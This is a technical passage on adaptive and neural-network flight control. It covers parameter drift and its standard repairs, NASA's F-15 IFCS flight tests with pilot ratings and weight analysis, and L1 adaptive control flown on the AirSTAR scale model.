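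Excitation also has to be strong relative to the disturbances. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), enough excitation makes the loop robust, while too little leaves the parameters away from their true values. The excitation must also be at the right frequencies. The command that destabilised the first simulation, a constant plus a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, was rich by the usual measure, but its energy was at frequencies where the model was wrong. Rohrs and colleagues warn that even with suitable excitation, the loop may tolerate only an extremely small modelling error.

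Insufficient excitation can also cause bursting. The plant runs quietly for a long time while the gains drift. When they cross the stability limit, the output oscillates violently. The oscillation provides enough information for the learning rule to restore good gains quickly, and the plant runs quietly again until the next burst. An operator who watched only the output would see long periods of excellent control interrupted by occasional, unexplained oscillations. The one-gain controller cannot recover in this way because its gain never falls.

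Good control makes all of this worse, because a steady output, like the shower's at 38 degrees, gives the learning rule little information. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2026) demonstrated the effect on a real beam, clamped at one end and shaken at a steady frequency. The adaptive controller learned to suppress the vibration, but when it kept learning after that, its parameters gradually drifted and the suppression deteriorated.

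Anderson's survey describes a related problem in indirect adaptation. A model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a controller change that looks right on the model may destabilise the plant. This can happen with the one-gain plant and its 0.1-second delay. With k fixed at 2, x decays at a rate of about 1.27 per second. An algorithm whose model omits the delay would fit this decay by estimating a at 0.73, when the true value is 1. The model would reproduce the slow decay very well, but it would also predict that a gain of 20 is safe, when that gain would make the real loop unstable.

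### The standard repairs

*Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control*, an early response to these problems, lists five kinds of instability, including drift and instability from learning too fast. No single repair works for every kind, and each of the four standard repairs reduces adaptation somewhat.

Suppose a dead zone makes the one-gain learning rule ignore readings below 0.15, three times the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise never exceeds 0.15, the drift stops once x has settled. If the noise is normally distributed, rare large readings still raise the gain k by about 0.007 a second. The gain then takes about nine minutes to go from 11.05 to the limit, compared with 16 seconds without the dead zone. A wider dead zone would slow the drift further.

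The drawback of a dead zone is that errors inside it remain. If a steady push on the plant holds x at 0.14, the controller will never learn to reduce it. The designer also needs a good idea of how large the noise and disturbances are. Paredes Salazar and Goel point out a further problem for vibrating structures. A dead zone reacts to the error at each instant, and an oscillating error passes through zero in every cycle even when the vibration is severe.

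An alternative is to average the squared error over a recent period and freeze learning when the root of that average falls below a threshold. Learning resumes if it rises above the threshold again. On the beam, this kept the parameters bounded and preserved the vibration suppression. A longer averaging period makes false stops less likely but delays the restart of learning after a sudden change.

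Theorists usually limit the weights with a method called projection. In the one-gain example, capping the gain k at 12 stops the noise from pushing it any higher, so the loop stays stable despite the delay. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that projection keeps every signal bounded, whatever the command, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the Rohrs counterexample. However, the bound on x, though finite, may still be larger than the machine can withstand.

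The limit also brings back the need to know the plant in advance. Suppose damage cuts the effect of the control to a twentieth of its original value. The one-gain plant now needs a gain above 20 and, with the delay, can tolerate a gain of up to about 300. The cap of 12, which was sensible for the healthy plant, now prevents the controller from stabilizing the damaged one. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection stopped the drift in its experiments, but that there is no well-defined procedure for choosing the bound. One suggestion is to run several experiments without projection and see how far the parameters move, but those runs allow the movement that the designer may be trying to prevent.

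Sigma-modification adds a leak that constantly pulls the gain towards zero or some other resting value. The rule becomes

k′ = g·x² − σk

where σ sets the rate of the leak. At g = 100 and σ = 0.05, noise adds about 0.25 a second and the leak removes 0.05k, so k settles near 5. This needs no estimate of the highest safe gain, though σ must be large enough for the noise in question.

The leak also erases what the controller has learned. After the noise is removed, k leaks from 11.05 to 1, the minimum the plant needs, in 48 seconds. Once k falls below 1, x grows from whatever trace of it remains until it is large enough for the learning rule to respond. It peaks near 0.1, and smaller bursts follow. Eventually x settles at about 0.022, where learning and leakage balance, whereas without the leak it would have gone to zero.

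*Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) simulates a controller with and without the leak. Without it, the controller regulated the plant very well under a persistent disturbance, but the learned parameters grew without bound. The leak keeps the parameters bounded but adds an error term to the guarantee, proportional to σ and to the square of the true parameters. Because the true parameters are unknown, the designer cannot calculate how large the remaining error may be.

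E-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of the error:

k′ = g·x² − μ|x|k

where μ is a constant. When the error goes to zero the leak stops, so the controller keeps what it has learned. But the leak acts most strongly when the error is large. If a disturbance causes an error that no change in the gain could remove, the rule still pulls the gain away from its learned value for as long as the disturbance lasts.

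Designers combine these repairs. NASA used both dead zones and weight limits on its F-15, and later flight programmes filtered the output of a fast learning rule so that its high-frequency part did not reach the control surfaces. The combination does not give a single figure for how much extra gain or delay the loop can tolerate. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, describes practically meaningful stability margins for adaptive systems as a long-standing open problem and offers a solution for one class of linear plants, in which the controller can measure every relevant state.

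### From one gain to a network

A neural network replaces the single gain with a vector of weights. In the simplest case the plant is x′ = f(x) + u, where f is an unknown function. The network computes an estimate of f as a weighted sum of features, which are fixed functions of x such as overlapping bumps along its range. If W is the vector of learned weights and φ(x) the vector of features, the controller is

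u = −cx − W·φ(x)

and the learning rule is W′ = g·φ(x)·x. The constant c is an ordinary fixed gain, and the network's job is to cancel f.

No finite network matches an arbitrary function exactly. Even with the best possible weights W*, an approximation error ε(x) remains, so f(x) = W*·φ(x) + ε(x). The Lyapunov function has the same form as before, with the squared distance between W and W* in place of (k − K)². Most of the terms cancel again, and the result is

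V′ = −cx² + x·ε(x)

Because of the last term, V is no longer guaranteed to fall everywhere. If the approximation error can be as large as 0.1 and c is 2, V is certain to fall only while x is farther than 0.05 from zero. Closer in, V may rise, so the weights may drift even with a perfect sensor and no delay. The approximation error acts like a persistent disturbance, so designers need the same repairs. The usual theorem then guarantees only that x ends up in some neighbourhood of zero and the weights stay bounded. Karafyllis and Krstic stress that such a result is of limited use unless the size of the neighbourhood is known.

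The bound on the approximation error also holds only within a region of states, usually the range that the designer's features cover. If they cover x from −3 to 3, for example, then outside that range the features may be close to zero, so that the network contributes almost nothing, or the network may extrapolate badly. A proof that relies on the bound must first show that x never leaves the region, which is possible only if the starting state and weight errors are small enough. If learning is slow and the error grows tenfold, as in the one-gain example at g = 0.01, x may leave the region during the transient, and the theorem no longer applies after that. Damage in flight is a particular problem because it can change f and push the state far outside its usual range at the same time.

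Persistent excitation also becomes harder to achieve. A network with 100 weights needs features that vary in 100 independent directions. When the plant holds steady at one value of x, the features are a constant vector, which determines one combination of the weights and leaves the other 99 independent combinations free to drift. Exciting all of them would mean driving the plant repeatedly through its whole range, which few operators would accept in service.

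These arguments also assume that the output depends linearly on the weights being learned. This is true of a network's last layer, but the weights in earlier layers act through nonlinear functions, so the cancellation in the proof no longer works. *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator* (Galatolo and Lippi, 2026) illustrates how far current theory reaches. It gives conditions under which the plant and the weights of a neural controller converge together. The result applies when both start close enough to their final state and the learning rate is small enough, and the convergence time grows in inverse proportion to the learning rate.

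Galatolo and Lippi verify every condition of their theorem in one worked example, a noisy nonlinear oscillator whose controller learns only its last layer. They explore learning in the inner layers through numerical experiments, without a proof. Their theorem uses the learning update averaged over all the states the plant might be in. A controller in service has only its latest measurements, and they leave that case for further analysis.

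## A neural network that learned in flight on NASA's F-15

In early 2006 NASA began flight tests of an F-15 with neural networks that changed their weights in flight. The networks used three of the standard repairs: dead zones, weight limits and a leak that grows with the error. The tests simulated two failures. The first made the aircraft less stable in pitch, and learning restored most of the lost stability margin. The second froze half of the horizontal tail. Learning improved the response in pitch, but one of the two pilots encountered an oscillation in roll.

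The aircraft was a pre-production F-15B, so heavily modified that it no longer represented the F-15s in service. It had two extra surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wing. The stick had no mechanical connection to any control surface, so the engineers could simulate a failure by changing the commands the flight computers sent to the canards or the tail.

The first generation of the Intelligent Flight Control System project used the indirect scheme described earlier. Its estimates fed an onboard program that recalculated the gains of a linear-quadratic regulator, according to Bosworth's slides, *F-15 IFCS*. The 2006 flights tested the second generation, which used the direct scheme. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, a paper by the two project pilots and their engineers, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues give its target. With a simulated failure,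 learning had to improve the aircraft's handling by one full level on the scale that test pilots use.

### The controller and its network

The second generation's basic controller used dynamic inversion. It took a model that predicts how a tail deflection will change the aircraft's rotation and ran it backwards to calculate the deflection needed for a desired change. Suppose the aircraft, left alone, would accelerate nose-down at 2 degrees per second squared, and each degree of tail movement adds 4 in the nose-up direction. To accelerate nose-up at 10, the aircraft needs 12 from the tail, so the controller moves it 3 degrees. If damage has halved the tail's effect, those 3 degrees supply 6, and the aircraft accelerates nose-up at only 4.

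Feedback corrects such errors. The controller compares the aircraft's rotation rate with that of the reference model and adds corrections based on the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. In pitch the reference model behaves like the damped spring described earlier. In roll it is simpler, and the wanted roll rate approaches the pilot's command smoothly, without overshoot. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues write the command that goes into the inverted model as

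commanded acceleration = U − U_ad

where U is the reference model's acceleration plus the feedback corrections, and U_ad is the output of the network.

The network was a simplified sigma-pi network. A full sigma-pi network multiplies its inputs together in various combinations, weights each product and adds up the results ("sigma" stands for sums and "pi" for products). With three inputs and a constant, the full version has eight terms. The engineers left out the products of inputs, which reduced the number of weights, made the effect of each one easier to analyse and let the network learn faster. They used separate networks for roll, pitch and yaw, with 6, 7 and 10 inputs respectively. The seven pitch weights were as follows.

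| Weight | Input | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| WQ1 | Pitch command U | Changes the overall pitch gain |
| WQ2 | Current pitch error | Changes the response to the current error |
| WQ3 | Accumulated pitch error | Changes the response to lasting errors |
| WQ4 | Roll command | Feeds roll into pitch |
| WQ5 | Yaw command | Feeds yaw into pitch |
| WQ6 | A constant | Re-trims the aircraft |
| WQ7 | Angle of attack | Adds a new feedback path |

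Eighty times a second, the computer changed each weight by

ΔW = −G · (U_err·B + L·|U_err|·W) · dt

B is the input to the weight, G is the learning rate and dt is the time step, 0.0125 seconds. U_err is the learning signal, a weighted sum of the current and accumulated errors. The first term in the brackets is the usual product of error and input. The second is the leak known as e-modification, and L sets its strength.

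Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues describe the second term as damping that limits the growth of the weights. The term must use the absolute value of U_err, because otherwise it would shrink the weights when the error was positive and enlarge them when it was negative.

The leading minus sign is there because the controller subtracts the network's output. If the aircraft pitches up too slowly, the error and the command are both positive, so WQ1 decreases. Subtracting a negative output then strengthens the command. The engineers let WQ1 go as low as −0.5. At that limit, ignoring any scaling of the input, the pitch command is 1.5 times as large as it would be without the network.

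The formula also shows that the leak does little. For a steady input and a steady positive error, the weight stops changing when the two terms cancel, at W = −B/L, regardless of the size of the error. The leak therefore limits the weight, but the limit is unrelated to the value that a damaged aircraft needs.

### Making the experiment safe

All the networks ran on one computer, while the flight controls ran on four redundant channels. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that using one computer for the networks kept the hardware and software simpler but added risk. The engineers assumed that the learning computer's signals could go "hard over" at any time, jumping to an extreme value and staying there.

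The learning rule came with a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. The project also tried to verify the system for flight with Lyapunov methods, but *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) calls the attempt "not conclusive". NASA instead relied on limiting what the networks could do to the aircraft, whatever values their weights took.

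A monitor in the redundant computers disengaged the networks if the aircraft left a permitted range of speed, altitude, attitude or acceleration. The monitor alone was too slow. When the engineers simulated a hardover in pitch, it disengaged them at 6 g, six times the acceleration of gravity, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. The pilots wanted disengagements to change the acceleration by no more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

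The engineers therefore added a floating limiter, which put a moving window around each network's command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the control surfaces could follow. The window drifted slowly towards the command. If the command reached the edge, the limiter held it to the speed of the drift, stopped the network from learning and started a timer. A tenth of a second at the edge disengaged the networks in pitch. The aircraft then returned to its conventional controller over one second. With this limiter, the simulated hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

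The engineers had to change the drift speed during a test. A healthy aircraft needs almost no correction from the network, so a slow drift gives good protection, but an aircraft with half its tail frozen needs a large and lasting correction within seconds. They used a slow drift before the failure, a faster one for the three seconds after it, and usually an even faster one after that.

The engineers also had to protect the airframe, because after a failure the remaining control surfaces move to unusual positions that can overload part of it even in a gentle manoeuvre. A computer model could predict 45 of these loads, but it needed more memory than the flight computers had. In the 2006 tests, the engineers kept to manoeuvres with predicted loads of no more than 70% of the design limit. Bomben and colleagues report that loads on the ailerons, the roll surfaces on the wings, exceeded this a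 few times, reaching up to 84%. For later flights the team used a limit of 80%. It checked the limit by simulating each manoeuvre repeatedly, with a hardover inserted half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs.

In flight, the pilots built up to each failure in small steps. They first flew the new controller with learning off, then switched learning on in the healthy aircraft, then introduced the mildest canard failure. They tested the frozen tail last. At each step they tapped the controls, rolled the aircraft and flew increasingly tight turns before attempting any precise task. Selecting a failure and engaging the networks took up to 14 switch and button presses, and the control room confirmed each selection. The pilot had three ways to disengage.

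The experiment was much safer than a real failure because disengaging returned the pilot to the healthy aircraft. After a real failure, a pilot who switches off the learning still has a damaged aircraft and a conventional controller designed for an undamaged one.

### The destabilised aircraft

The canards normally move with the angle of attack, and without this movement the aircraft is unstable in pitch. To simulate a loss of stability, the engineers multiplied the canards' response by a chosen number. A multiplier of 1 left the response unchanged, and 0 stopped the canards from responding. Negative values reversed the canards' movement, which made any deviation grow faster.

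The first flights used multipliers down to −0.5, where the effect was milder than the simulation had predicted. A software change then allowed multipliers as low as −1.75, at which the aircraft was only just stable without learning. When Bosworth reported the results, the pilots had flown with learning at multipliers down to −1.5.

He measured the stability margins from frequency sweeps, in which the pilot moved the stick back and forth, slowly at first and then faster. The gain margin here is how far the gain can fall before the aircraft becomes unstable. It differs from the gain margin in the shower example because an unstable aircraft needs a minimum of feedback to keep it from diverging, just as the one-gain plant needed k to be greater than a. The phase margin is how much extra lag the loop can have before it becomes unstable, expressed as an angle, where a full cycle is 360 degrees.

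| Canard multiplier | Gain margin without learning | Gain margin with learning | Phase margin without learning | Phase margin with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.0 | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.5 | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | 0.6 dB | not flown | 12.4° | not flown |

At −1.5, the gain could fall by only about 18% without learning, and by about 44% with it. This is the programme's best result. Without any information about the failure, the networks gave an aircraft close to instability roughly the margins it had with a much milder failure.

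The improvement looks smaller when measured as the extra delay the loop can tolerate, which is each phase margin divided by the frequency at which it applies. At −1.5, this delay rose from about 0.15 to 0.21 seconds. At −1.0, it fell from about 0.24 to 0.20 seconds, even though both margins in the table went up. The higher gain had made the loop act at higher frequencies, where the same delay causes more phase lag.

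Bosworth also compared the aircraft's response with that of its reference model. Flight tests have established a band around such a model within which pilots cannot distinguish an aircraft's response from the model's. Learning brought the response closer to this band but not inside it, though it did make the response more consistent across failure sizes.

### Why the weights did not settle

All these measurements came after a standard series of manoeuvres, which also trained the networks. Ideally the weights would have settled by the end of the series. WQ2 came closest to settling, and it changed roughly in proportion to the size of the failure. With the larger failures, WQ3 and WQ7 never clearly settled. WQ3 depended heavily on the accumulated error, which took time to return to zero after a failure and kept the learning signal outside its dead zone.

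The largest change came from the frequency sweep. No aircraft of this size can follow the stick in the fast part of a sweep. The reference model allows for some of this, but enough error remained to drive the learning. The pilot then repeated the sweep at a multiplier of −1.5 without resetting the weights. WQ1 reached its limit of −0.5 and the loop gain rose again.

The second sweep brought the aircraft closer to its reference model but reduced the high-frequency gain margin, which is how much further the gain can rise before the system becomes unstable. A tendency to resonate appeared at about 15 radians per second. Bosworth warns that continued learning of this kind could eventually make the structure vibrate. A pilot would not fly a frequency sweep in normal service, but Bosworth notes that a gust, an abrupt reaction to a failure or a turn to avoid a collision might affect the weights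 similarly.

Like the shower's rule, this one responds only to the tracking error and has no term for the stability margin. At first, raising the gain improves both tracking and margin, because an aircraft that has lost stability needs more gain both to follow the model and to avoid diverging. Past some point, which the rule has no way to detect, more gain still improves tracking but reduces the stability margin at high frequency.

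When Burken, Hanson and colleagues redesigned the system, they found another problem with WQ1, described in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. Its input, U, included the feedback corrections, which the controller calculated from the same error as the learning signal. The product of the two therefore behaved much like the square of the error and nearly always had the same sign. This is almost the one-gain rule k′ = g·x². The leak and the weight limit were the main restraints on WQ1.

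A delay of four or five time steps, about 50 to 60 milliseconds, in passing signals between the learning computer and the flight computers made the problem worse. Because of this delay, every stick movement produced some error that no weight could remove, and this error still pushed WQ1 in the same direction.

Bosworth expected the adaptation to start responding once the margin was so small that oscillations began. This looks optimistic because, according to the later analysis by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, the oscillations would have made the weight grow even faster and could have continued after the pilot stopped moving the stick.

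### Pilot ratings and pilot-induced oscillation

The project used Cooper-Harper ratings to assess how the aircraft felt to fly, which stability margins do not measure. A pilot flies a set task and scores the aircraft from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) according to the precision achieved and the effort required. Ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1, meaning satisfactory without improvement. Ratings of 4 to 6 are Level 2, meaning the pilot can still do the task adequately but the deficiencies deserve fixing. Ratings of 7 to 9 are Level 3. At 7, the pilot cannot achieve adequate performance with tolerable effort, although control is not in doubt. A 10 means that the pilot will lose control at some point.

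A second scale, from 1 to 6, covered pilot-induced oscillation, which a pilot sustains while trying to stop it. The pilot acts as a controller with his own gain and delay. If the aircraft responds later than he expects, or in an unfamiliar way, each correction takes effect after the motion has already reversed and pushes it further. The usual remedy is for the pilot to reduce his gain by making smaller movements or letting go of the stick. On the scale, 1 means no undesirable motion, 4 means an oscillation that does not grow, and 5 means one that grows when the pilot flies tightly.

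One task was formation flying at a distance of two aircraft widths from an F-18. The pilot moved out of position, returned, and then tried to keep his wingtip missile launcher lined up with a small area around the other cockpit at least 75% of the time. In the other, he followed an F-18 through a 3 g turn and held his gunsight on it. The desired accuracy was 5 thousandths of a radian, or about 5 to 7 feet at the distances flown.

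With the canard multiplier at −0.5, neither task was difficult even without learning. Pilot A's score for precise formation flying went from 2 in the healthy aircraft to 3 with the failure, and back to 2 with learning. Pilot B's score went from 1.5 to 4, then improved to 2 with learning. In the gunsight task, Pilot B found pitch slightly better with learning, but his score for precise aiming from side to side worsened from 3 to 4.

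### The frozen tail surface

The F-15's horizontal tail has two halves, called stabilators, which move separately and, as on the X-15, control both pitch and roll. The engineers froze the left one, either at its position in steady flight (the trim position) or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. With one half frozen, pulling the stick back produces only half the normal pitching force and also rolls the aircraft. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) found that moving the stick fore and aft produced more roll than pitch.

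The size of the offset mattered mostly until the controller had re-trimmed the aircraft. After that, all three failures produced the same response to small stick movements, so the differences between the failures in formation flying probably came from the learning or the pilot.

The table gives the ratings for precise formation flying. Pilot B scored pitch and roll separately when learning was on.

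| Left stabilator | Pilot | Cooper-Harper, learning off | Cooper-Harper, learning on | Oscillation, learning off | Oscillation, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4, later 3 | 4, improving to 3 |
| −2° | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −4° | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| At trim | B | 4 | pitch 4, roll 7 | 4 | pitch 2, roll 4 |
| −2° | B | 3 | pitch 4, roll 7 | 2 | pitch 2, roll 5 |
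| −4° | B | 3 | pitch 4, roll 4 | 2 | pitch 2, roll 2 |

Both pilots had rated the healthy aircraft 2. The clearest success was Pilot A's flight with the stabilator at −2 degrees. He said the aircraft felt less sluggish and that he no longer noticed the coupling between pitch and roll. His impressions matched the measurements, in which the peak of the pitch response moved from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second and the unwanted roll near that frequency fell by about 30%.

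Pilot B, with the same failure, got into a roll oscillation and rated the aircraft 7. The same happened with the stabilator at trim, but not at −4 degrees. In those two cases, learning took the aircraft from Level 1 or Level 2 to Level 3, although it was meant to improve the aircraft by one level.

Two pilots are a very small sample, and their own learning could affect the ratings. Pilot A first met the failure at trim with little practice and gave it a 5 for precise flying. A fault in a flight control channel ended that flight before he could try it with learning on. On a later flight, he rated the same failure, again without learning, at 3. His rating with the network learning was also 3, which would have appeared to be a two-point improvement if compared only with his first rating.

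The order of the tests was also a problem. Each pilot was to fly the healthy aircraft, then the failure without network learning, and then the failure with it, so the pilot's practice may partly explain the small improvements in the table. It cannot explain why Pilot B's ratings got worse. Bomben and colleagues suggest bringing in guest pilots who have not practised on the milder failures.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes think that the pilots' own adaptation may also have affected how the networks' weights adjusted. To move straight up or down in formation, a pilot with a frozen stabilator has to push the stick diagonally, and both pilots came to do so without thinking. The aircraft's pitch and roll then rose and fell together. As with the constant command in the Rohrs example, signals that always move together cannot determine several weights separately.

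### Two weights and a dead zone

To find the cause of the roll oscillation, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a linear model of the aircraft, held them constant and calculated the model's response. A normal aircraft's roll response weakens gradually as the stick moves faster, but for the two flights that Pilot B had rated at 7, it dropped sharply starting at about 4 or 5 radians per second. The pitching motion that came with each roll was also in the opposite direction from that in the other flights, although nobody knew whether this contributed to the oscillation.

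The analysts then changed one weight at a time for the flight at −2 degrees. When they reduced WQ4, which feeds roll into pitch, from its recorded 0.33 to zero, the roll response looked much more normal, but sideways stick movements disturbed the pitch more.

The better remedy was to adjust the roll network's first weight, WP1, which had reached only −0.15. When the analysts moved it to its limit of −0.5 and left WQ4 unchanged, the roll response returned to what it should be, with no apparent drawback. Pilot B's flight at −4 degrees supports this. That flight had the next-highest value of WQ4, but WP1 offset the effect of WQ4 and no oscillation occurred.

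WP1 did not change because of its dead zone. The engineers had set the dead zones by flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulated healthy aircraft, recording the errors and adding 20%. This stopped the networks from adapting to ordinary flying. But formation flying is mainly a pitch task, and its roll errors stayed below the threshold even while the aircraft oscillated in roll, so after the initial jolt of the failure, the input to WP1's learning was zero for the rest of the task.

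The design also had a separate dead zone for each weight, so some weights could keep growing while others on the same axis did not change, as Burken, Hanson and colleagues point out. The pitch network kept using WQ4 to remove the coupling, but the roll network did not make the matching change. A smaller dead zone would have let WP1 respond but exposed the weights to more of the small errors that cause drift.

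This explanation fits the roll oscillations in formation, but it doesn't cover the pitch oscillations in the gunsight task. In that task, Pilot B's pitch oscillation rating worsened from 2 to 5 with the stabilator at trim and from 2 to 4 at −2 degrees, while his roll ratings stayed the same or improved. Pilot A's rating worsened from 2 to 3 at trim. Bomben and colleagues conclude that learning made the aircraft much more prone to pitch oscillation after a stabilator failure. The growth of WQ1 is a plausible cause, since it raises the pitch gain, but the published analysis of individual weights covers only the formation flights.

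### What the protections cost

Of the protections, the dead zones most clearly reduced the benefit, but the weight limits also reduced it. WQ1 generally reached its limit of −0.5 during formation flying with a frozen stabilator, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suspect that a wider limit would have improved the pitch response. But the same limit stopped WQ1 from growing further in the second frequency sweep of the destabilised aircraft, so no single value would have suited both failures.

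Burken and Larson report that the floating limiter disengaged the networks 14 times. The project team did not regard these as false alarms in normal flying, and Bosworth's slides attribute the safety disengagements to very aggressive pilot inputs. But a pilot whose aircraft has just been damaged may well make such inputs, and would then lose the adaptation when he most needed it.

The limits on acceleration and structural load also kept the failures mild. The engineers ruled out offsets beyond 4 degrees because a sudden return to the healthy aircraft would have been too violent. As a result, the pilots coped well without the network's help, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes call the ratings without learning "disappointingly benign". Learning could improve little on an aircraft already rated 3. The gradual build-up had a similar effect because it gave the pilots practice on small failures before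 they judged the large ones.

An early version of the basic controller had very high gain and handled the simulated failures almost by itself, but it risked exciting vibrations in the airframe. The engineers lowered the gain to prevent this, which made the aircraft much less tolerant of failures, so the networks had to contribute far more.

For the next version, Generation 2a, the engineers removed the feedback corrections from the network's inputs, so that WQ1's counterpart no longer multiplied an error by itself. They also replaced the separate dead zones with one per axis, changed the learning rate and the yaw controller, and added a term that makes the weights decay. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report that Generation 2a performed significantly better in flight with control-surface failures than both the earlier networks and the controller without learning.

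The redesign drew on detailed knowledge of how the earlier networks had failed with a frozen stabilator. That is normal engineering, but it fits poorly with the aim of handling unforeseen failures. The original system had already needed a lot of tuning, much of it by trial with pilots in the simulator, and Bomben and colleagues admit that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

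## Flight tests of faster and simpler adaptation on AirSTAR and the F/A-18

After the F-15 flights, NASA's Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control project tested two other ways to make adaptation safe in the first seconds after a failure. L1 adaptive control estimates the effect of the failure very quickly, but filters the estimate before it reaches the control surfaces. It flew between 2009 and 2011 on AirSTAR, a remotely piloted scale model of an airliner. The other approach used two to four learned weights, down from 23 on the F-15, and flew on a full-size F/A-18 fighter. Both approaches changed the learning rule to control the transient, and neither used a neural network.

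### A fast estimate and a slow command

Naira Hovakimyan of the University of Illinois and Chengyu Cao helped develop L1 adaptive control. According to the University of Illinois' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, its main contribution is separating estimation from control, so that the estimate can update as fast as the computer allows while the loop keeps a known tolerance for delay.

The one-gain plant from earlier, x′ = ax + u with a unknown, shows how it works. Suppose the designer wants x to decay as x′ = −x. The plant can then be written as

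x′ = −x + u + d, with d = (a + 1)x

where d collects everything the designer does not know. The controller repeats three steps every T seconds.

The first is a state predictor, a small simulation of the plant that runs alongside it and uses the current estimate d̂:

x̂′ = −x̂ + u + d̂

If d̂ is wrong, the prediction x̂ moves away from the measured x. The second step turns this difference into a new estimate,

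d̂ = (x − x̂)/T

For small T, the new estimate equals the average of d over the previous step. The AirSTAR computer ran 600 steps a second, so its estimates were less than two milliseconds old.

An estimate this fast is also very sensitive to noise. With T = 1/600, an error of 0.05 in a single reading changes d̂ by 30. The third step is therefore a low-pass filter, which passes slow changes and weakens fast ones:

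u′ = −ω(u + d̂)

The filter's bandwidth ω sets how fast the command u moves towards −d̂, the value that would cancel the unknown part of the plant. At ω = 10, the bad reading moves the command by only about 0.5.

The bandwidth now matters more than the learning rate. These calculated results assume that a = 1, x starts at 1 and the estimate is immediate.

| Filter bandwidth ω (radians per second) | Largest distance from the ideal decay | Delay the loop can tolerate |
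|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.24 s |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.14 s |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.07 s |

A wider filter keeps x closer to the ideal but makes the loop less tolerant of delay. With the 0.1-second delay used earlier, the loop is stable at ω = 10 and unstable at ω = 20.

*Robust Adaptive Control of Linear Parameter-Varying Systems with Unmatched Uncertainties* (2020) sets out the two parts of the transient bound for plants whose dynamics vary. The designer first calculates a reference system, in which the filter acts on a perfect estimate. The real plant stays within a fixed distance of this system, and faster sampling makes that distance as small as the designer likes. The reference system stays within a fixed distance of the ideal response, and that distance depends on the filter. Both limits apply from the start. By contrast, the Lyapunov proof for the one-gain rule allowed a tenfold transient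 when learning was slow.

The bound depends on several assumptions. The designer must know how large the unknown part can become and how steeply it can grow with the state. The filter must also be fast enough for that worst case. The test for this uses the L1 norm, which gives the method its name. For example, if a can lie between −3 and 1, the test requires ω to be above 2, although the loop with a = 1 is stable for any ω above 1. *L1 Adaptive Controller* (2019) lists a further assumption for the sampled version, that the plant's first response to a command has the same direction as its final response. An aircraft's height does not satisfy this assumption, because the tail pushes the aircraft down slightly as it raises the nose to climb.

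### The AirSTAR flights

The AirSTAR aircraft was a 5.5% scale model with two small jet engines, a wingspan of 6.5 feet and a take-off weight of 54 pounds. The pilot and the flight control computer were in a ground station linked to the aircraft by radio. NASA had scaled the model's weight and inertia as well as its size, so it moved like a full-size airliner but 4.26 times faster.

In March 2010 the L1 controller flew the AirSTAR aircraft for about 14 minutes while engineers reduced its stability in pitch and roll to neutral, as the University of Illinois' *March ’10 Deployment* recounts. They simulated the loss of stability by making some of the control surfaces respond to the aircraft's motion in a way that amplified it. At the end of the flight they also locked the two left segments of the four-segment elevator.

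The hardest piloted task was an offset landing. The pilot began 1,800 feet from a simulated runway, 90 feet to one side and 100 feet up, and had to swerve to line up with the runway and touch down in a marked box. Gregory, Xargay and colleagues' *Flight Test of L1 Adaptive Control Law* gives these Cooper-Harper ratings.

| Stability removed in pitch and roll | Stick connected directly to the surfaces | L1 controller |
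|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 |
| 100% (neutral) | 10 | 5 |
| 125% (unstable) | no rating given | 7 |

In the two degraded cases the aircraft had also lost half its pitch control, because two elevator segments were used to destabilise it. A rating of 10 meant the pilot expected to crash. The rating of 7 is still Level 3, although the pilot landed safely. Light turbulence made the degraded aircraft somewhat less stable than planned, so these results may slightly understate the controller's performance.

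The engineers also used L1 to hold the aircraft near and beyond the stall, where NASA wanted aerodynamic data. They widened the angle-of-attack filter to improve tracking there. As the theory predicts, this reduced the delay the loop could tolerate, from 146 to 116 milliseconds, which corresponds to about half a second on a full-size aircraft.

With this filter the controller followed commands between 15 and 20 degrees, beyond the stall at about 12 degrees. In May 2011 the engineers raised the command towards 30 degrees. The elevator reached its limit near 25 degrees, and the aircraft departed from controlled flight and then recovered. In another test, which Gregory, Xargay and colleagues describe in *L1 Adaptive Control Law in support of Large Flight Envelope Modeling Work*, the ailerons stayed at their limit throughout a flat turn with 8 degrees of commanded sideslip. The aircraft settled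 at about 7.5 degrees and remained stable. The L1 controller had no gain that saturation could drive to its maximum, as had happened with the MH-96 on the X-15.

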